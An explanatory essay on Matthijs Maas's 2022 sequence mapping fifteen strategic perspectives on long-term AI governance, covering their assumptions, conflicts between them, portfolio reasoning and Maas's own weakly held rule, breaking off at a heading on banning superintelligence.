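# Matthijs Maas's "Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance" (2022)

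## What problem did the sequence set out to solve?

*Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* is a sequence of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its author, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, sorted views on how to govern advanced AI into fifteen "strategic perspectives". He wanted to show what each view assumes, what it recommends doing soon, and where one group's plan might help or hinder another's.

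Maas published two posts in the sequence on 2 July 2022, an introduction and an essay on what the field needed before it could act sensibly. He has a doctorate in law from the University of Copenhagen. His current staff page, the Institute for Law & AI's *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*, lists him as a senior research fellow and the author of *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). His work on the sequence was supported by the AI-FAR team (AI: Futures and Responsibility) at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and by the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research organisation, chiefly through its 2021 summer fellowship. With the AI-FAR team, he studied how global governance could adapt to extreme technological risks, according to CSER's *Matthijs Maas*. The same introduction circulates under two titles, *Strategic perspectives on long-term AI governance* and *Strategic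 Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*.

Maas uses "transformative AI" (TAI) to mean AI whose effects on the long-run course of society are extreme and practically irreversible. An upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution would qualify, as would an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. The more familiar term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is defined by ability rather than effects. It refers to AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can do, and a system could in principle transform the world without that ability.

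Maas defines long-term AI governance as the study and shaping of the norms, policies, laws, political processes and institutions that affect AI, with the aim of good outcomes far into the future. "Long-term" describes the outcomes, so the field includes work on a rule for an AI product already on sale if that rule will affect outcomes much later.

### A small field without a shared plan

Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, guessed that about 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for its very long-term effects. Maas described a small pool of researchers at a handful of institutions, in a field that had not yet settled on its basic questions. Many of them did not know what the others were working on, or which assumptions had led a colleague to pick one project over another. The sequence set out to address their ignorance of each other's assumptions. Maas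 thought this problem serious because the field judges itself by its impact. Researchers who want the arrival of TAI to go well fail by that standard if they cannot tell which policies would help, even if their work improves understanding.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had complained before Maas that he had trouble finding enough good work to fund. Muehlhauser (2021) blamed three bottlenecks in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. Few people accepted longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, and fewer still also had the skills for AI governance. Nobody could say with confidence which "intermediate goals" were worth pursuing, or even which would do more good than harm. And it was hard to define research projects on that question that he could hand to people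 who were not longtermists.

Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing such goals with veterans of the field, and he reported "very little consensus". The veterans disagreed even on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. He suspected that agreement had shrunk over the previous few years, perhaps only because there were now more veterans. Given this disagreement, he mostly advised newcomers to build skills and credibility so that they could be useful once it was clearer which goals to pursue.

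One reader objected, having asked around at several of the main institutes and repeatedly heard that nobody was working on intermediate goals. The reader thought the work would be fairly easy once someone tried, and suggested that a sensible goal was to equip key decision-makers to choose well when the moment came. Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of this work privately over the years, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already lean towards its conclusions. Even the goal of making governments smarter about AI had opponents, some who thought it harmful and more who thought it would not matter much.

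The exchange points to two different problems. If the arguments sit in unshared documents, a map like Maas's addresses this directly by collecting them in one place. If people have read the arguments and remain unconvinced, a map can show them where they disagree, but not which of them is right.

Clarke reached much the same diagnosis by reviewing who was doing what in the field. He placed this work on a spectrum from strategy research, which looks for high-level goals, through tactics research, which looks for plans to reach them, to the drafting, advocacy and implementation of actual policies. He saw the problem in strategy research, citing surveys in which respondents differed widely on how AI might cause an existential catastrophe and how likely one was. He noted that the field could also be divided by "theories of victory", complete stories of how humanity gets through the transition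 to advanced AI, but left that to others. Maas, who had commented on Clarke's draft, took up roughly this task six months later.

In October and November 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people it considered knowledgeable, and 107 replied. Rethink Priorities said it ran the survey because limited strategic clarity still seemed to be a key bottleneck.

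### Clarity, consensus and coherence

"Strategic clarity" had become a stock phrase by then, and Maas's second post distinguishes it from two things that people easily confuse with it.

- **Strategic clarity** is having a grounded, detailed model of both the technology and the policy world, one that yields a roadmap for action in the near term.
- **Strategic consensus** is the state in which almost everyone in the field shares the same roadmap.
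- **Strategic coherence** is the state in which different groups' actions do not catastrophically interfere with one another, whether or not the groups agree.

In a hypothetical field of two groups, the Harbour group expects a single company to build TAI within ten years and plans to get careful people hired there. The Hill group expects governments to build it in about forty years and is training civil servants. Each group has clarity because it has a model and a plan that follows from it. The groups lack consensus, but they have coherence because getting careful people hired at the company doesn't undermine the work with civil servants.

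If the Hill group now decided that the company was a menace and lobbied to have it broken up, both groups would be as clear as before, but they would no longer be coherent, because success for one would waste years of the other's work. If the Hill group instead came to share the other group's forecast and plan, the field would have consensus. If the groups shared only an unease about AI, with no forecast or plan, they would not have consensus in Maas's sense, which requires a shared roadmap.

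Muehlhauser had already distinguished clarity from consensus in a footnote. He wrote that Open Philanthropy did not need experts to agree before it felt clear enough to spend large sums, though he took their lack of agreement as a sign that clarity was missing too. Maas also asked whether consensus was desirable. A field with one roadmap would not waste effort arguing over what to do, but it is uncertain which assumptions are true. If everyone adopts the ten-year forecast and TAI takes forty, the whole field will have prepared for the wrong thing. A portfolio of different views, each clear on its own terms, might therefore be acceptable or even preferable, provided that the groups don't interfere with each other. Either way, somebody needs at least one clear account of the world to act on, so clarity comes first.

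This argument is good as far as it goes, but it depends almost entirely on the proviso. A portfolio of investments works because a loss on one holding doesn't damage the others. Political actions are not always so independent, and Maas gave examples of conflicting perspectives in a reply to a reader of the introduction. People who want policies written expressly for future TAI would talk openly to policymakers about AGI, while others would rather not raise it. People who want to back one developer in a race would tie the community to that developer, which conflicts with attempts to build a joint international programme.

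Talking to policymakers is the harder case, because any one group can raise AGI with them and the groups that prefer silence can't undo it. If ten groups think that raising it would backfire and one thinks it would help, that one group's choice decides the matter for all eleven.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed situations like this, where several agents can each take a step that affects everyone, and all of them want only the common good. If each acts on her own judgement, the step is taken more often than it should be. Suppose that a disclosure would do harm, that each of five groups has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly thinking it helpful, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty groups it is 88%. Real groups read the same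 things and tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower these figures, but having more independent actors still makes it more likely that the most mistaken one decides the outcome.

Their remedy is a principle of conformity, which discourages agents from acting alone in such cases. This is awkward for Maas's scheme, because groups that disagree about the world can follow such a principle only if they agree on the principle and on when it applies. So where views recommend opposite actions and one side's action cannot be undone, coherence seems to need a small consensus about procedure, which was perhaps achievable in a field of 60 people.

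Many conflicts are milder than this. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues later compared nine "strategic visions" in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* and found that some objectives, such as better cybersecurity at AI developers, are desirable under almost all of them. The value of other objectives depends on the vision. For example, a larger American lead over China looks less valuable to those who hope to preserve an international balance of power. Groups can pursue the shared objectives together without settling their other disagreements. The harder conflicts are over the remaining objectives, and Muehlhauser's question about the pace of AI progress is one of these. If one group tries to slow AI down because it thinks speed is dangerous, and another tries to accelerate it because it thinks delay is dangerous, each needs the other to fail.

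Two campaigns that cancel each other out would probably pass Maas's 2022 test, since the result is a waste and not a catastrophe. When Maas (2023) restated the three terms in *Advanced AI governance*, he dropped the word "catastrophically" and asked that initiatives not "interfere with, counter, or erode one another". The two campaigns fail this stricter test. The 2022 version is easier to meet, but it allows a good deal of wasted effort.

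### Four orders of work

To show what was missing, Maas sorted the field's research into four orders.

First-order work maps the "strategic parameters", the features of the world that determine which actions would help. These include technical parameters, such as how soon TAI arrives, and governance parameters, such as how policymakers perceive AI and which rules will already cover it. Maas's later review for the Institute for Law & AI, *Advanced AI Governance*, adds a group of parameters about who will develop and deploy the systems. Clarke had explained why such facts matter for strategy. If TAI is near, slowly growing a large field of experts is less promising. If progress comes in a sudden jump, only a few actors are likely to matter much, and most of the value lies in influencing them.

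Second-order work assesses the options by identifying what talent, money and institutions the field has, which firms and governments it might influence, and which levers those actors could use. Maas's examples of levers include export controls, arms control treaties and the internal policies of AI labs.

Third-order work sets out a theory of victory, an account of what solving the problem would look like and how present actions lead there. Without one, there is no basis for choosing which lever to pull first. One of Maas's examples is a model by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Dafoe reasoned that someone, perhaps a chief executive or a head of state, will at some point make the decisions that matter, and that research helps by providing assets for that moment. Trusted advisers are as much an asset as written findings.

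Fourth-order work compares theories of victory. Export controls on advanced chips illustrate how each order builds on the ones before it. Researchers studying parameters would ask how far AI progress depends on scarce chips, and those studying options would ask which governments could restrict their sale. Someone proposing a theory of victory would then explain how the restriction leads to a good outcome, for instance by giving a careful developer more time. Fourth-order work would compare this theory with others, such as one that needs two rival states to build TAI together, whose supporters would see the same controls as close to sabotage.

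Maas placed only his own project in the fourth order. He thought the existing work was rich, but it had not led a large part of the community to agree on any one roadmap, and the positions people had voiced informally did not cover all the possible ones. More research of the same kinds might not have changed that. A better forecast of when TAI will arrive, for example, helps each group refine its own plan but does not help it understand the other groups' plans.

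The mapping serves Maas's three aims unequally. It helps coherence most, because people need to know about each other's plans to avoid undermining them. It helps clarity less directly, by making people state assumptions they had left vague, and it is unclear whether it brings consensus any closer. The mapping also depends on the third order having been done well. Maas had to reconstruct any theory of victory that nobody had written down, drawing on years of research and more than two years of conversations, and he called his views tentative.

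### What counts as a strategic perspective

The unit of comparison is the "strategic perspective", which Maas defines as a cluster of correlated views with four parts:

1. broadly shared assumptions about the main technical and governance parameters;
2. a loose theory of victory;
3. a set of historical analogies, for comparison, inspiration or guidance;
4. intermediate goals, together with near-term actions that contribute to them.

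The imaginary Harbour group fits the form easily. It assumes that one company will build TAI within ten years. Its theory of victory is that careful people inside the company will make the first system safe, its intermediate goal is to get them into senior posts, and its action for this year is to recruit them.

Maas uses "cluster" and "correlated" to claim only that certain assumptions, hopes and recommendations tend to occur together. Two people who share the ten-year forecast can still want different responses to it, and people with quite different forecasts may support the same bill.

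The argument often depends on the analogies. The Harbour group might point to the Manhattan Project, where a few scientists inside one programme determined whether the bomb would work. A critic could reply that those scientists had little say over its use.

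## What are the fifteen perspectives, and where do they conflict?

Maas's introduction, *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, gives each perspective a name and a one-line slogan that he called oversimplified. The table uses his names and order but paraphrases the slogans. The last column, which is not his, sorts the perspectives by what their supporters would try to change. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it.

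| Perspective | Slogan, paraphrased | What it would change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploratory | We know too little to act usefully or safely, so do good research first and let it guide action | Nothing for now |
| Pivotal Engineering | Prepare to align the first AGI at the first attempt, then use a "pivotal act", a single decisive step, to deal with any unsafe systems | The technology |
| Prosaic Engineering | Improve alignment methods on existing systems, spread them widely and get AI labs to reduce their risks | The technology |
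| Partisan | Choose one contender in the race and help it get to TAI first, safely, for good ends, or both | Who builds it |
| Coalitional | Set up a shared programme to build TAI, so that nobody has to race and everyone gains | Who builds it |
| Anticipatory | Pass rules now with future TAI expressly in mind | Regulation |
| Path-setting | Pass rules for today's AI that will be good precedents for TAI | Regulation |
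| Adaptation-enabling | Keep new AI institutions flexible, so that they don't get stuck in a bad form and can take on TAI later | Regulation |
| Network-building | Gather a large, able and influential community to advise whoever makes the key decisions at "crunch time" | The people and institutions that decide |
| Environment-shaping | Improve institutions, norms, cooperation and tools, so that later decisions about TAI go better | The people and institutions that decide |
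| Containing | Coordinate so that TAI comes late or never | Whether anyone builds it |
| System-changing | Change the world's basic arrangements first, because no good outcome is possible otherwise | The people and institutions that decide |
| Skeptical | Wait and see, because TAI is impossible, the far future has no moral priority, or nobody can reliably shape it | Nothing for now |
| Prioritarian | Work on other existential risks, which are more certain, more urgent or easier to reduce | Nothing for now |
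| "Perspective X" | Something Maas hadn't thought of | Unknown |

Maas planned to set out the assumptions behind each perspective in later posts. He published only the slogans and some replies to readers, so readers mostly have to infer any assumptions the slogans don't state.

### The technology, and who builds it

The two engineering perspectives differ over whether researchers can practise on weaker systems first. Maas's slogan for Pivotal Engineering describes a one-shot "final exam", which implies that nobody gets a second try if the first AGI has the wrong goals. Prosaic Engineering, by contrast, seems to depend on lessons from existing systems carrying over to much stronger ones, and on labs using the tools that researchers give them.

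Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, researchers use the term for an act that secures a good outcome for humanity or makes one far more likely. In one example, a limited AI copies fifty researchers into software and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives each of them about 27 years to work on alignment in a single day. Curing cancer doesn't qualify, because it wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI system soon afterwards.

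The definition of "pivotal" is deliberately strict. Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck until an ace appears, where a red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well and a black ace is one that turns out badly. A step that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while one that raised it from 50% to 51% would be well worth taking but wouldn't qualify.

So Pivotal Engineering also requires that a step this large exists and that somebody can take it. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes an alternative in which humanity changes course through many acts by many people and institutions. This takes more coordination, but it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks. Someone persuaded by this could accept everything about the final exam and still reject Pivotal Engineering, probably in favour of Coalitional or Environment-shaping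 work.

Partisan and Coalitional plans both seem to depend on only a few organisations being able to build TAI. If fifty could, backing one of them would achieve little, and so would a joint programme of five. A Partisan must also believe that finishing first brings a lasting advantage and that outsiders can judge which developer deserves it. Maas's slogan for this perspective puts "and/or" between safety and good values, but a Partisan may face a hard choice between the two, since a developer can be very careful and still have dreadful plans for TAI. Coalitional plans need rivals who would rather share than race, and some way to check that none of them is secretly running a second programme.

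### Three ways to regulate

The three regulatory perspectives are the easiest to confuse. Suppose a parliament is drafting its first AI law. An Anticipatory drafter requires a licence for any system that could run a country's entire research effort without people, although no such system exists. A Path-setting drafter writes a rule for medical chatbots, which are already on sale, requiring an outside auditor to test each one before release. She cares about the patients, but she also hopes everyone will take outside audits for granted by the time transformative AI arrives. An Adaptation-enabling drafter wants the regulator to be able to redefine which systems the law covers without a new vote, and he wants the law to expire after five years unless parliament renews it. He has no strong view on licences or audits.

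All three clauses could go into the same law, but they depend on different assumptions. The Anticipatory drafter assumes she can describe TAI well enough now to write a workable rule for it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, grant that such a rule can prevent harm, but they think governments have been terrible at predicting technology. They cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to get ahead of home taping but became mostly obsolete almost at once because of the personal computer.

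A more alarming case, from Maas's glossary of the field, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), is the Outer Space Treaty of the late 1960s, which banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could position nuclear weapons in space without technically putting them in orbit. The glossary's term for this is "governance misspecification". A law's wording is a stand-in for its purpose, and complying with the wording may not achieve that purpose if the drafters misunderstood the technology or the technology changed.

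Path-setting depends on early rules lasting. Winter and Bullock think that they do and that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. They mean this as a warning, but it helps a Path-setter who gets the first rule right. TAI must also resemble today's AI in whatever respect the rule addresses. For example, an audit before release is a useful precedent if the danger from TAI begins at release, but if it begins while the system is still in the lab, regulators will have learned to check too late.

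Supporters of the Adaptation-enabling perspective also worry that laws are hard to change, so they want to build flexibility into them. This conflicts with the strategy of setting precedents, which relies on the same difficulty to make good rules last. Maas does not name this conflict. For example, an expiry clause that lets parliament correct a bad audit rule also lets it drop a good one.

Flexibility may not be enough either. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, US export controls in the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" by a speed threshold that started at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, but computers improved faster than the rules changed, and the controls became less and less effective at keeping computing power from American adversaries. An Adaptation-enabling plan therefore needs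 institutions that can keep up, and enough time between the first warning and the arrival of TAI for them to do so. Maas seems to have had something like this in mind at first. A reader noticed that one of his tables still used an older name for the perspective, "capability-scalable", which suggests rules that grow with the systems they cover.

Winter and Bullock themselves recommend a strategy similar to Adaptation-enabling. They want governments to avoid overregulating now while building the expertise, access to information and flexible legal powers to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They assume that TAI could plausibly arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that governments will inevitably have to oversee it, and that building the capacity for this takes years. Supporters of Adaptation-enabling, by contrast, could regulate heavily today as long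 as the rules stayed easy to change. Winter and Bullock also concede that their plan rests on some predictions, such as that TAI would have military uses, so they differ from an Anticipatory drafter partly in how much they need to foresee.

Maas's slogan for the Anticipatory perspective doesn't require strict measures such as licensing, although the two are discussed together. A law that promised future developers of transformative AI immunity from lawsuits would also be Anticipatory.

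Path-setting is also not clearly distinct from ordinary regulation. A later literature review by Maas covers work on today's AI whether or not the people doing it are thinking about future systems. A Path-setting bill could match an ordinary consumer-protection bill word for word. The difference would appear when its supporters had to bargain, because a Path-setter should be willing to give up some protection today for a better precedent.

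### The people and institutions that decide

*What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023) defines "crunch time" as a concentrated period of important decisions about TAI. Network-building prepares for that period. It assumes that the period will come, that the community will recognise it, and that whoever is in charge will want advice. Muehlhauser similarly advised newcomers to build skills and credibility until the goals became clearer.

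The 2023 post gives several reasons to doubt the first two assumptions. The most important decisions may already have been made, or people's influence may decline gradually without any peak. Key information may also stay inside one lab. An observer whose estimate that crunch time has begun jumps from 5% to 65% knows to change plans, but one whose estimate hovers at 48% indefinitely does not. Maas's glossary adds that decisions can lock in an outcome long before any public crunch time, so a network that saves its influence for crunch time might wait too long. Some preparation, such as planning for particular scenarios, would be useful either way.

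Environment-shaping works only if general improvements carry over to decisions about TAI and there is enough time for slow work on institutions and norms to matter. It doesn't need a single decisive period. Arbital objects to this kind of work, and defines "pivotal" narrowly so that nobody can justify a project by saying that it makes nations friendlier, which makes an arms race less likely, which helps with AI. It argues that such reasoning could justify almost anything, including papers that academics would have written anyway. This is a fair warning about how people choose projects, but it defeats Environment-shaping only if there is a pivotal act that someone could work on instead.

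System-changing rests on the strongest claim of the fifteen, that no good outcome is possible without fundamental change. Its supporters must think that the present order would lead to a bad outcome even if AI were perfectly aligned, and that they can replace it before TAI arrives.

### Stopping, or waiting

Containing is the only perspective for which Maas published a longer case at the time. *Paths Untaken* (2022), which appeared on Verfassungsblog five weeks after the introduction, argues that the more pessimistic we are about alignment, the more we should prefer containment. It then uses historical examples to consider whether containment could work. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. English investors did not invest in mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.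 Maas thought that people underestimate how often restraint happens because they rarely remember weapons that were never built.

Maas did not conclude that restraint would be easy for AI. Several factors that helped in earlier cases seemed to him weaker or absent for AI, including public aversion to the technology and a long development path with nothing profitable along the way.

The slogan also covers both delaying TAI and never building it. Someone who wants a delay presumably thinks the extra time will be useful, for instance to make progress on alignment, and can support the Prosaic engineers. But someone who wants TAI never built may see the same engineers as removing the last obstacle to building it.

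The remaining perspectives would leave AI alone for now. An Exploratory researcher is busy, but holds off on policy until the research is better. One of the three Skeptical reasons, that nobody can reliably shape the future, starts from much the same uncertainty. The two part ways over whether more research would reduce it. The other Skeptical reasons are independent of this one, so a person could think TAI imminent and still be a Skeptic on moral grounds. Prioritarians accept that existential risks matter and think that others deserve the effort more. (In ethics, "prioritarian" usually means giving extra weight to the worse-off, which has nothing to do with Maas's use.)

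### The conflicts Maas named

One of the two conflicts Maas named in his reply to a reader is over whether to raise AGI with policymakers. Anticipatory work involves raising it, while supporters of some versions of Path-setting, Network-building and Pivotal Engineering would avoid the subject "for different reasons". Maas didn't give the reasons, but they aren't hard to guess. A Path-setter with a sensible bill about chatbots may worry that mentioning AGI would lead legislators to dismiss it as science fiction. A network-builder may want to protect a reputation for sobriety until a critical period. A pivotal engineer may fear that hearing about AGI would make a government want to have it.

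*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* has arguments for both camps. The mere perception that a technology is speculative can delay useful regulation, even when that perception is wrong. But terms like AGI let the public hold labs to account for what they say they are trying to build, which is worthwhile even if one doubts they will succeed. The glossary also notes that the leading labs use these terms prominently. This weakens the case for silence a good deal, since keeping quiet about AGI achieves little when the companies are advertising it.

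The second conflict is between Partisan work, which backs one developer, and Coalitional work, which seeks a joint programme. Backing a developer would associate the whole community with it, including members who never agreed, and a rival government would then have little reason to trust the community's plan for a joint programme. Maas said that the problem extends to multilateral versions of Path-setting, which presumably need the same trust to get states to agree on common rules. Backing a developer first seems to do more damage than trying a joint programme first, because people whose joint programme fails can still back a developer afterwards, though perhaps a weaker one, while people known to have taken a side will struggle to be accepted as neutral mediators.

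Maas also wrote that Pivotal Engineering, Containing and Anticipatory work may require far-reaching, hard-to-reverse actions based on limited information. Coordination matters most in these cases because one mistaken group can decide the outcome for everyone.

### The optimism table

The introduction had a second table, in image form, that arranged the perspectives by how optimistic or pessimistic they are overall about the technical and governance parameters. Maas labelled this table oversimplified too.

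A reader worried that the format implied that your levels of technical and governance optimism determine which strategy you should adopt. The reader thought you can infer a lot about a person's beliefs from their strategy, but that the same two levels of optimism are compatible with many strategies, and picking the best one would take many more dimensions. The reader suggested a scatterplot, like the "political compass" charts that place people by their politics, so that one strategy would not crowd out others nearby. Maas agreed that a scatterplot would be much better, but said he wasn't good with the editing tools and promised to add the reader's disclaimer in the meantime.

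The objection is right, and the list of parameters in Maas's second post, *Components of strategic clarity*, shows why. The technical parameters include how soon and how suddenly TAI arrives, and what could go wrong. Someone who expects alignment to be easy and TAI to arrive in three years is optimistic about alignment and probably alarmed about the timing, and a single score can't show both. Partisans and Coalitionists could also agree on both scores and differ only over whether the leading developer deserves their trust.

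A reader may not even be able to infer someone's forecast from the policy they favor. BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a page from an online course, points out that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who treat AI as a "normal technology", end up close to Winter and Bullock's policy from a very different forecast. If so, the same strategy fits a range of forecasts, and knowing that someone wants governments to build capacity first doesn't tell you whether they expect an upheaval within ten years.

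### A plan with no obvious home

Another reader asked where a plan that they did not necessarily endorse would fit: give everyone an accurate picture of the risk from misaligned AI, and expect them to act sensibly on it. Someone else guessed Environment-shaping. Maas replied that it depends on what the persuaders want. He would call the plan Anticipatory if they want a specific policy adopted, and Environment-shaping if they have no strong view about policy and want the people they convince to work out the right choices for themselves. As the reader worded it, the plan is Environment-shaping.

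Under Maas's test, two people could give the same speech to the same committee and belong to different perspectives because only one of them has a bill ready to propose. An observer therefore can't sort people by their activities alone, and has to ask what they expect to happen next. The test also gives an odd result when the bill would ban building transformative AI, because it classifies the speech as Anticipatory when it is surely Containing as well.

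The case also complicates the first of Maas's two conflicts. Some Environment-shapers want to tell everyone the true risk, which requires talking about AGI, so they belong with the Anticipatory camp on that question. Others, who are quietly improving a ministry's procedures, might prefer that the first group said less about it.

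## How can a researcher use the list, and should anyone pick one perspective?

The main objection in the comments on *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* came from a reader who identified with ten of the fifteen perspectives. The reader argued that there are many ways to make the future go better, and that people should pursue more or less all of them, taking opportunities as they arise and adapting when the facts change. The reader rewrote Maas's list as things to do. Containing became high-level coordination to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and Partisan became giving the leading developer a longer lead and wiser, more benevolent leadership.

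The new list is easier to agree with, partly because it leaves out the beliefs behind each perspective. Without its demand for fundamental change, System-changing seems to become just the general improvement of institutions, which hardly anyone opposes. The Skeptical entry seems to have become gaining influence generally, which doesn't fit the belief that nobody can reliably shape the future. So the reader supports all ten kinds of work, though one person could hardly hold the assumptions behind all of them.

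Another commenter, tamgent, agreed that a community should pursue many strategies, but doubted that the reader would personally give them all equal weight. Tamgent suggested putting a probability on each and dividing resources to match. When the reader asked "Probabilities of what?", tamgent said that "proportions" of a finite budget would be a better term. The reader accepted this, but didn't think that dividing a budget amounted to adopting a perspective.

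Maas liked the idea of calling the entries levers or pathways, and he agreed that "perspective" wrongly implies that you have to pick one. People can combine actions from several perspectives, and he thought a portfolio was probably better than a single consensus view while so much about transformative AI remains uncertain. But he also agreed with tamgent that some options become less worth pursuing once you take a stronger position on how things will go.

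The reader is right about actions, since nobody has to choose between funding alignment research and funding a better regulator. But the question "probabilities of what?" has a good answer, because you can put a probability on TAI arriving within ten years or on early rules lasting, even if you can't sensibly put one on Path-setting, which is partly a recommendation. When money or time is short, those probabilities affect how you should divide it, so the beliefs missing from the reader's list matter.

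### When a portfolio makes sense

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a portfolio. Suppose a funder has ten researchers to divide between two projects and thinks there is a 70% chance that TAI arrives within ten years. The early project helps only if TAI arrives by then, and the late project helps only if it arrives afterward. If a project helps, each researcher on it adds one unit of good, however many others work on it. A researcher's expected contribution is then 0.7 units on the early project and 0.3 on the late one, so the funder should put all ten on the early project, despite the 30% chance that it won't help.

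The answer changes if each extra researcher adds less than the one before. If a project's value grows with the logarithm of its staff, the funder should choose the number x on the early project that maximises 0.7 ln(x) + 0.3 ln(10 − x). Setting 0.7/x = 0.3/(10 − x) gives x = 7, so the staff are split in proportion to the probabilities, much as tamgent first suggested. Other assumptions about returns would give a different split, but spreading the effort is worthwhile because returns diminish.

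In a post on ways of framing AI strategy, Stein-Perlman (2023) makes a similar point about research. He thinks some possible futures deserve more attention than their probability alone would justify, for instance because people can influence them more. But he expects diminishing returns to studying any one of them, "at least at the community level", so he wants the community to diversify.

That qualification matters for individuals because one person's work barely changes how crowded a project is. She can usually put all her effort where it adds most, given her skills and what others are doing. Tamgent found it hard to hold more than two neighbouring beliefs at once, and said that this matched their own work. Holding only two is a problem only if everyone else is drawn to the same two. So a researcher can reasonably work within one perspective, but a funder who supports fifty researchers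 needs a reason to fund work in only one perspective.

### Maas's own portfolio, and when he would abandon it

When a reader asked "Which are you?", Maas gave a rule that he described as weakly held:

- By default, pursue a portfolio of Exploratory, Prosaic Engineering, Path-setting, Adaptation-enabling, Network-building and Environment-shaping work.
- If TAI is extremely near and the chances of alignment are reasonably good, switch to Anticipatory work and Pivotal Engineering.
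- If alignment is extremely unlikely to succeed, switch to Containing.

Maas's default choices mostly provide information, help other perspectives or keep options open. But he is wary of the drastic steps in the three perspectives he would switch to. These positions are consistent if waiting to learn more is worthwhile only while there is time to use what is learned.

Maas also listed his likely biases. He thought his background in governance and international law inclined him towards the three regulatory perspectives, especially in multilateral form, and towards Coalitional plans. It inclined him against purely technical approaches, unilateral action and attempts to break with existing systems. His portfolio doesn't simply follow these biases, since it includes Prosaic Engineering and leaves out Coalitional work. It also includes Adaptation-enabling, although he was not yet convinced that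 there was enough reason to make either that or Containing a major pillar for direct action. He wanted people to study both in more detail.

A rough formula from Stein-Perlman helps explain why Maas reserves Containing for extreme pessimism. If each unit of work raises the log-odds of success by the same amount, its effect on the probability of success, p, is proportional to p(1 − p). Alignment work done when the chance of success is 1% therefore raises that chance by only about 4% as much as the same work would at 50%. At 20%, the figure is 64%. So moderate pessimism is not much of a reason to give up on alignment research, but near-certainty of failure is. The formula doesn't show whether containment would work any better.

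What the rule recommends now depends on how short timelines are. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecast is about AI's capabilities, but Maas defines TAI by its effects on society, which could take longer. He also never said how many years count as "extremely short". Still, if the forecast is right, the timeline would seem short by any reasonable definition.

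On that forecast, the choice depends on how likely alignment is, and people inside the AI companies disagree about that. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two employees who support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

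Maas's rule doesn't clearly cover either view. Someone who gives alignment a 40% chance of success thinks failure is more likely, but 40% is neither "reasonably good" nor "extremely low". Read literally, the rule leaves that person with the default portfolio even if TAI is a year away. But building networks and improving institutions usually take much longer than that, and Maas noted that many of the perspectives look less workable when time is very short.

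One way to fill the gap, which Maas does not propose, is to prefer a temporary pause to a pivotal act when the odds are middling, because a government can lift a pause if there is good news about alignment, but nobody can undo a pivotal act that went wrong. This works only if the pause binds every developer close to building TAI. Whichever option people favour, they would have to prepare it before it is time to switch, because they probably couldn't draft a workable law or negotiate a pause in a few weeks.

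### Stating assumptions and testing them

Neither published post in the sequence recommends declaring which perspective you hold. The sequence starts from the problem of hidden assumptions, and Maas offered the map as the remedy. He was reluctant to disclose his own views before finishing the sequence because he didn't want to anchor readers. He still shared them, with a warning, for readers who wanted to know, then added that he had probably been more explicit than he intended.

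Disclosure still seems a sensible lesson, provided that people state their assumptions and not just a label such as "Anticipatory", which gives colleagues little to discuss. For example, a researcher might say, "I want a licensing law now because I expect TAI within ten years, and I doubt that parliament could pass one in a crisis." A colleague could then dispute the timeline or the claim about parliament.

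A reader suggested that Maas make such claims testable by listing, for each perspective, evidence that should change your mind about how plausible it is, including evidence that might emerge over the coming years or decades. The reader described this as a forward-looking version of the historical analogies. Maas called it a great suggestion and said he would aim to add it, but the posts that would have contained it never appeared in the sequence.

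One entry might be that a Prosaic Engineer should worry if methods that kept one generation of models behaving as intended stopped working on the next. Someone with an Adaptation-enabling view should worry if a regulator had full power to update its rules but let them go out of date. A Coalitionist should be encouraged if two rival developers let each other's inspectors in. Writing these entries down in advance helps because people are good at explaining away evidence after it arrives.

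Another reader, looking back at the post, first asked which perspectives were true, but came to think it more useful to adopt each one in turn and look for ideas, considerations and possible actions. For example, a Path-setter who spends an afternoon thinking as a Partisan might notice that the audit rule in her bill would delay the most careful developer if rivals abroad ignored the rule. She could then fix the bill without becoming a Partisan.

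Imagining yourself into a perspective is a good way to find options, which you then have to check against the evidence. I wouldn't treat it as a replacement for asking what is true, because Maas's rule requires a judgement about how near transformative AI is, and the exercise can't supply one.

### A worked example: banning superintelligence

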